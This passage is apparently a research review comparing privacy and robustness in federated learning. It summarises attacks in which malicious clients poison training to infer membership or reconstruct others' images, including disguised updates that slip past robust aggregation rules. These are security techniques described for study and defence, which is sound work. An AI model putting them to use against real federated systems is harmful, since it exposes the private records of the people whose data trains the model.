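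For strongly convex losses, Allouah and colleagues matched the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, using a rule they call SMEA. For every possible group of n − f updates, the server finds the direction in which the group varies most. It then averages the group for which this largest variance is smallest. Privacy noise spreads over all directions, so it adds much less variance in any single direction than in total. The drawback is that SMEA takes a lot of computation, since with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, the server has to check about 17 trillion groups.

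The proof is also limited to a simple loss, the squared distance to the data, and to small ε. With 100 clients and 1,000 records each, ε must be below about 0.007. The group notes that another proof technique avoids this restriction but gives a somewhat weaker bound.

The guarantee for Allouah and colleagues' algorithm assumes that no record's gradient exceeds a fixed length. This fails even for the one-parameter model wx with squared error, whose gradient, 2x(wx − y), grows without limit as w moves away from the solution. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption, but its error bound still contains a separate penalty for combining privacy noise with robust aggregation. In tests on handwritten digits with 20 honest clients and total ε values from 3 to 23, its algorithm matched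 or beat the one by Allouah and colleagues.

The conflict also arises without a central server. Ye and colleagues found that when clients exchange models directly with their neighbours, privacy noise increases the error from defending against malicious participants.

### Noise that cancels between clients

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, reduce the loss of accuracy without trusting the server with exact updates. In their algorithm, CafCor, every pair of clients uses a shared secret seed to generate noise. This noise cancels in the sum, like the masks in secure aggregation, but is small enough for the server to compare individual updates. Each client also adds a little independent noise, which keeps the combined result private after the shared noise cancels.

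The server still receives very noisy individual updates, so CafCor needs an aggregation rule that works despite the noise. Like RandEigen, its rule repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and reduces the influence of outliers along it. It then keeps the weighted average from the step where that variation was smallest. This gives nearly the same guarantee as SMEA without checking every group.

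Some of the shared noise remains, because a malicious client needn't send its half. The privacy part of the error therefore grows with f. For models with more parameters than there are clients, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

- d/(nε²) if each client adds independent noise
- (f + 1)d/(n²ε²) with CafCor
- d/(n²ε²) if a trusted server adds the noise and there are no attackers

With 100 clients, five of them malicious, these are in the ratio 100 to 6 to 1.

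In tests with these numbers, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on clothing, the same as training with a trusted server and no attackers. With independent noise, accuracy hardly exceeded 30%. When the malicious clients gave their seeds to the server, the digits model needed more noise and its accuracy fell by eight percentage points.

The privacy guarantee in these tests was weak, with client-level ε between 26 and 40. At ε = 26.4, the factor e^ε is about 300 billion, so the guarantee alone does not rule out membership inference or recovery of the nine-digit patient number. The honest clients in this comparison also had similar data, which makes false updates easier to recognise.

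### When the server is trusted

*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, November 2026) studies a setting where clients trust the server with their exact updates. The noise comes after the server has compared these updates, so it doesn't hide false ones within a round.

Another problem is that the median can need more noise than the mean, because the server must add enough to hide the largest change one client could cause. Suppose four clients send −1, −1, 1 and 1, and a fifth changes its value from −1 to 1. The mean moves from −0.2 to 0.2, but the median moves from −1 to 1, so hiding the change in the median takes five times as much noise. With more clients, one client's effect on the mean keeps shrinking, while the median can still move from −1 to 1. The trimmed mean behaves more like the mean. If the server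 drops 250 values from each end of 1,000, it averages the other 500, and one honest client can move the result by at most 1/500 of its own change.

Xiang and colleagues use the trimmed mean and reduce each client's influence further by mixing its message with the previous round's published result. If the old result gets a weight of 0.9, a client can change the new one only a tenth as much, so the server can add a tenth of the noise. Without this mixing, their error bound grows indefinitely as training continues.

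They also proved a lower bound for client-level privacy, and their algorithm matches it for strongly convex losses, up to a factor that depends on the loss. For ordinary neural networks, a gap remains. In the bound, if f of the n clients are malicious, they raise the privacy part of the error by a factor of (1 + f/n)/(1 − f/n)². With 250 malicious clients out of 1,000, that is about 2.2, much smaller than CafCor's factor of f + 1. In simulations with those numbers, where each client held only two classes of images, the trimmed mean was the most accurate defence with privacy noise. It also beat CafCor, but CafCor doesn't rely on a trusted server.

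The table compares the assumptions behind these results. An ε of 1 means something different in almost every row.

| Work | Who adds the noise | What ε protects | Whom the clients trust | What the work measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerraoui and colleagues (both papers) | Each client | One record, in one round | The server to follow the protocol, but not with exact updates | Whether a sufficient condition for robustness holds, and accuracy |
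| Allouah and colleagues (trilemma) | Each client | One record, over all rounds | The same | The lowest loss that any algorithm can guarantee |
| Islamov and colleagues | Each client | One record, over all rounds | The same | The gradient's size during training, and accuracy |
| Allouah and colleagues (CafCor) | Each client, mostly in cancelling pairs | One client's data, over all rounds | The same, and honest clients to keep shared seeds secret | The loss that one algorithm guarantees, and accuracy |
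| Xiang and colleagues | The server | One client's data, over all rounds | The server, with every exact update | The lowest error that any algorithm can guarantee, and accuracy |

### Clipping and noise as a defence against poisoning

Differential privacy can also protect against poisoning. If a trusted server clips every update and adds noise for client-level privacy, no single client can greatly change the probability of any outcome, including a backdoored model. With ε = 0.5, one malicious client can raise the probability of a backdoor to at most 1.65 times its original value, plus δ. Allouah and colleagues cite work showing that privacy and robustness help each other when the server isn't curious.

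This protection weakens quickly as more attackers collude. For ten malicious clients, the factor is e⁵, or about 150. The protection also depends on the server adding the noise, because a malicious client asked to add its own can leave it out.

Zhang and Hu (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Variance Reduction and Differential Privacy*, measured the benefit on pictures of clothing. They averaged clipped updates with and without added noise, so any difference in accuracy came from the noise, whose standard deviation was a tenth of the clipping limit. The noise reduced accuracy when few clients were malicious, but improved it when about 10% to 25% were. Above 25%, both versions failed.

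Bulyan, a robust rule, did clearly better than either. Zhang and Hu call the protection from noise free but limited, which fits their results. Their own method adds momentum, which smooths each client's gradients over time, and keeps only the largest entries of each update. It raised accuracy by up to 67 percentage points with 20% of clients malicious and a client-level ε of 1.01.

However, they assume that malicious clients can corrupt their own training but must still clip their updates and add noise honestly, and that some form of verification enforces this. A client that can send any update, as most work on robust aggregation assumes, could do more damage.

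### More noise can reduce overfitting

The trilemma concerns the loss on the clients' training data. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, July 2026) instead studies generalisation error, the difference between the model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. A model that depends heavily on individual records tends to generalise poorly, and privacy noise normally reduces that dependence.

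They assume that clients add noise to protect single records from a curious server, which uses SMEA, and that malicious clients can see everything the server sees. Their proof uses an attack in three steps:

1. The malicious clients behave inconspicuously and collect the honest clients' updates.
2. They use membership inference to decide whether a particular record is in the data.
3. If they conclude that it is, they send false updates as far from the honest ones as the robust rule will accept.

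The final model then depends strongly on one record. More noise spreads out the honest updates, so the attackers can go further in the third step, but it also makes the second step harder.

When privacy is weak, the second step has a substantial chance of success whatever the exact noise level, so adding noise mainly helps the attackers and generalisation error rises. The error starts to fall once ε/√ln(1/δ) drops below a constant that depends on the problem. Privacy is then strong enough that the second step rarely succeeds, and the error approaches zero as ε and δ do.

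Experiments on synthetic data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs showed the same rise and fall, though less clearly for the photographs. The experiments involved only seven clients, usually with one malicious, because SMEA needs so much computation. The attacker used a standard poisoning method instead of the three-step attack, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to the attack used in the proof.

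A model can have a low generalisation error and still be bad. If too much noise stops it from learning anything, it does equally badly on training data and new data, so its generalisation error is close to zero. The result therefore doesn't contradict the trilemma. Boudou and colleagues add that the privacy budgets used in practice usually fall in the weak range, where more noise makes generalisation worse.

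## Attacks that poison in order to infer

Some attackers poison first, sending false data or updates to make the model reveal more about other people's records. The malicious clients in the proof by Boudou and colleagues instead infer a record's membership first and then poison the model. If they know the random seeds that honest clients use to generate noise, they can subtract the noise and determine membership with certainty in the first round.

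### Mislabelled copies of a record

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this for ordinary training on pooled data. The attacker has a photograph and wants to know whether another contributor supplied it. The attacker adds a few records to the training data and later queries the trained model.

The attacker adds copies of the photograph with a wrong label, because if all the copies were correctly labelled, the model would learn the photograph whether or not anyone else had supplied it. The effect is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by majority vote among, say, the three most similar training images. Suppose the photograph shows a ship. The attacker adds one copy labelled "ship", one copy labelled "truck" and a slightly altered version labelled "truck", then queries the model once with the photograph. If the original is in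 the training data, the three nearest images are the three identical ones, and "ship" wins by two votes to one. If it isn't, the altered version takes the third place and "truck" wins.

Neural networks respond similarly, though less cleanly. The false copies turn the correctly labelled original into an outlier, a record that contradicts the rest of the data. A model's output on an outlier depends heavily on whether it trained on that record. For one CIFAR-10 image of a ship, the model's confidence in the correct label was at least 99.98% whether or not the original was in the training data. After the attacker added 16 mislabelled copies, confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% when the original was in the data and at most 2.4% when it wasn't.

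Adding eight mislabeled copies of each target raised the share of members that the attack identified from 7% to 59%, while it misclassified only one non-member in 1,000. The copies need to have the same wrong label, since mixed labels made the attack less effective than it was without poisoning. Typical records lost the most protection. Among the 5% of images that were hardest to identify, four copies raised the attack's success rate from 0.1% to 43%, whereas the rate for the easiest 5% was already 73% without poisoning.

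Cryptography that hides the training computation doesn't prevent these attacks, because the attacker follows the protocol and only chooses its own data. Tramèr and colleagues argue that differential privacy would prevent them, because its guarantee holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one.

### Getting past robust aggregation

AgrEvader, published in 2023, resembles the active attack by Nasr and colleagues. In both, a malicious client makes the shared model worse on the target record and checks whether another client's training repairs the damage. In AgrEvader, the malicious client gives the record a wrong label and treats continued correct classification as a sign of membership.

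An update computed only from mislabelled records may look suspicious to the server, so AgrEvader mixes in gradients from correctly labelled ones. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, refined this disguise in an attack called FedPoisonMIA. The malicious client sends

α g_attack + g_mask

where g_attack comes from the mislabelled targets and g_mask from correctly labelled records. The attacker chooses α and the masking records to make the update differ in direction from honest ones as much as possible, but no more than the two most different honest updates differ from each other.

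Suppose the honest updates are (1, 0.5), (1, 0) and (1, −0.5), and the attack gradient is (0, 1), more than 60 degrees away from all of them. With α = 0.5 and a masking gradient of (1, 0), the client sends (1, 0.5), which is identical to one of the honest updates. A robust rule may then discard an honest update instead of the attacker's, and this honest update is the "scapegoat" of the title.

The table shows the share of records whose membership each attack inferred correctly when clients had similar data. A passive observer scored 64% on the hospital stays and 58% on the CIFAR-10 photographs under plain averaging. Mo and colleagues propose the angular trimmed mean, a defence that drops the updates with the largest average angle to the others.

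| Server's rule | AgrEvader, hospital stays | FedPoisonMIA, hospital stays | AgrEvader, photographs | FedPoisonMIA, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80% | 90% | 70% | 91% |
| Median | 76% | 91% | 70% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 76% | 88% | 70% | 86% |
| Angular trimmed mean | 74% | 80% | 63% | 71% |

The median protected the photographs fairly well against FedPoisonMIA but did not protect the hospital records at all. These figures somewhat overstate the threat because they come from each attack's best round, which a real attacker couldn't easily identify, and because the attacker saw every honest update. When the attacker saw only the updates of the clients it controlled, FedPoisonMIA's accuracy on the hospital records fell by 3 to 9 percentage points. Accuracy also fell as more honest clients joined.

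All these attackers need the target record or something close to it. In *Truth Serum*, a similar-looking image was enough, though the attack then identified fewer members. An attacker who wants to see data they don't have must use poisoning differently.

### Magnifying another client's image

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Client-side Gradient Inversion Against Federated Learning from Poisoning*, gave malicious clients a version of the gradient magnification that Wen and colleagues had designed for a malicious server:

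1. The attacker trains a model that works normally except on one target class, where its loss is extremely high.
2. Over several rounds, malicious clients push the shared model towards this one, mixing in honest gradients as a disguise.
3. An honest client trains on an image of the target class. Because the loss is so high, this image's gradient dominates the combined update.
4. The attacker subtracts successive shared models and searches for an image that matches the difference.

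About a fifth of the clients in the tests were malicious. Usually only one image of the target class contributed to the combined update, which made the attacker's task much easier. The average LPIPS was 0.38 without a robust rule, 0.36 with Multi-Krum and 0.35 with Bulyan, so neither rule helped. AFA, which compares updates with a reference computed from clean data, raised it to 0.46. Even a score of 0.35 is far from an exact copy, though Wei and colleagues report that the images' main features remained visible.

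They also argue that the attack breaks differential privacy, because hiding the magnified gradient takes more noise. This conflicts with Tramèr and colleagues, who are right if clients clip each record's gradient before adding noise, because clipping undoes the magnification.

### The maliciously curious client

*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, June 2025) studies a single "maliciously curious" client that manipulates its own updates to reconstruct other clients' data. This client knows the model, the number of clients and the batch size, but cannot see the others' data or individual updates. If the server excludes it, it may rejoin under another identity. The server is honest and may use a robust aggregation rule, and the other clients may add noise for privacy. Yue, Jin and colleagues present their analysis as the first of this threat, but Wei and colleagues'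 attack, which uses several malicious clients, is an earlier example.

The attacker obtains the combined update by subtraction, then searches for images whose simulated combined gradient matches it. It uses an autoencoder, a network that can turn short codes into images, to keep the candidates plausible. Since the attacker doesn't know the server's rule for combining updates, it tries several simulations, including an average, an approximate median and a random choice of one client's gradient as a stand-in for Krum. Finally, it sends a poisoned update, which may be a reversed gradient, random noise or a gradient from backdoor training.

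Unlike the attack by Wei and colleagues, this poisoning doesn't target particular images. It is meant to keep the model poorly trained, because gradients from early training are easier to invert. The theoretical argument is an upper limit on the average reconstruction error (the root mean squared error, or RMSE) in round k of FedSGD. Leaving out constant factors, it is

√k · √(f(w₀) − f(wₖ₊₁)) + kσ + e₀

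where f is the training loss, σ the privacy noise and e₀ the largest error in the initial round. As training lowers the loss, the gradient can drift further from the initial one, so the limit rises. If poisoning slows training, the limit rises less.

However, lowering the upper limit on the error doesn't prove that the actual error is lower. The proof also includes no poisoned update or robust rule, so Yue and colleagues present the effects of both as conjectures and test them by experiment.

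### What each defence did

Ten clients trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. In every round, each client took five local steps on batches of 100. Without a defence, all three kinds of poisoning made reconstruction more accurate than it was with passive observation. Reversing the gradient tended to work best, but it was conspicuous because it cut the model's accuracy on digits from 81% to 48%.

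During the first 20 rounds, stronger privacy noise lowered the reconstruction error, which Yue and colleagues attribute to slower training. In later rounds, the strongest noise raised the error, as intended. But slower training can't explain an effect in the first round, because every client still starts from the same model and extra noise can only remove information from its gradient.

The robust rules included Krum, the median, DnC and FreqFed. DnC drops updates that stand out along the direction in which the updates vary most, and FreqFed averages the largest cluster of similar updates. Except where noted, the next table compares leakage with that of an undefended system facing the same attacker.

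| Attacker | Robust rule alone | Robust rule with privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| Only observes | Rules tended to increase leakage | Leakage could still be higher |
| Plants a backdoor | Rules could increase leakage | Krum with noise increased it |
| Reverses its gradient | The median reduced leakage on clothing, but DnC could increase it | Krum with noise increased it; on clothing, adding noise to DnC or the median reduced leakage compared with the rule alone |

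Leakage rose even when the attacker only observed, so the defences themselves can increase it without any poisoning. Better model accuracy didn't guarantee better privacy. When the attacker reversed its gradient, FreqFed with noise raised accuracy on digits from 49% to 65%, but leakage also increased.

Yue and colleagues say in their abstract that a badly chosen defence can improve the quality of the reconstructed images by 10 to 15% compared with no defence. They don't tie this range to a particular rule or dataset, and they show the errors for each defence only as curves.

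### Fewer updates in the mix

Yue and colleagues suggest that robust rules might increase leakage because they can slow down training and because they can leave fewer clients' data in the combined update. Krum is the extreme case of the second effect, since it leaves the attacker only one client's update to invert instead of a mixture from all ten.

In an experiment in *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a single client's update to a model's last layer revealed almost completely which labels its data contained. Averaging the updates of five clients made the attacker's estimate of how often each label occurred no better than an uninformed guess. The attacker was passive, and attacks on full updates can recover more.

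The results for Krum fit this explanation, but those for other rules don't. With one suspected attacker, DnC keeps about nine of the ten updates, yet it could increase leakage when the attacker reversed its gradient. The median, which also doesn't select a single client, tended to increase leakage to a passive observer.

Slower training explains some of these cases. With a passive attacker, the four rules lowered accuracy on digits from 82% to between 59 and 75%. But when the attacker reversed its gradient, DnC raised accuracy from 50% to 58% on digits and from 46% to 61% on clothing. This suggests that DnC improved training rather than slowing it, so neither reason explains the extra leakage under DnC well.

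Another possibility is that DnC removes the attacker's own reversed gradient, which otherwise distorts the combined update. The search Yue and colleagues describe doesn't subtract that gradient first. If this is the cause, an attacker who subtracted it would also do better without a defence, and DnC would appear less harmful. Applying each rule to the same set of updates from the same model would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

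### How far the result reaches

The reconstructions were poor from the first round, when a passive attacker's average error was about 0.29 for digits and 0.33 for clothing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain grey rectangle of average brightness would have an error of about 0.31 and 0.35. The attack produced recognisable digits and clothes, but the autoencoder may have supplied those shapes. Yue and colleagues don't report the control that Guo and colleagues used, in which the attacker receives random noise instead of a gradient.

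The data also favoured generic pictures because each client had mostly one or a few classes. A picture of a typical shoe would resemble many of the images held by a client with mostly shoes. The network, LeNet-5, has roughly 60,000 parameters, fewer than the 78,400 pixel values in one client's batch of 100 images, so the gradient alone can't determine the images.

Poisoning had a modest effect where the paper gives exact figures. After ten rounds, a backdoor attacker's error was 1 to 11% lower than a passive observer's, depending on the dataset and how the network's starting weights were chosen. Changing how those weights were chosen lowered the passive observer's error on the clothing dataset by 14%, about as much as the main effect reported for a bad defence.

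The experiments give good reason to measure leakage before adopting a robust rule, but they don't show that such rules generally expose recognisable private records. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published replication or reply. By contrast, *Robust Federated Learning Mitigates Client-side Training Data Distribution Inference Attacks* (2024) reports that existing robust rules gave some protection against a different kind of inference, in which clients try to infer the distribution of others' training data. InferGuard, a rule designed to prevent this, did much better than existing defences on five datasets, but it has no formal guarantee.
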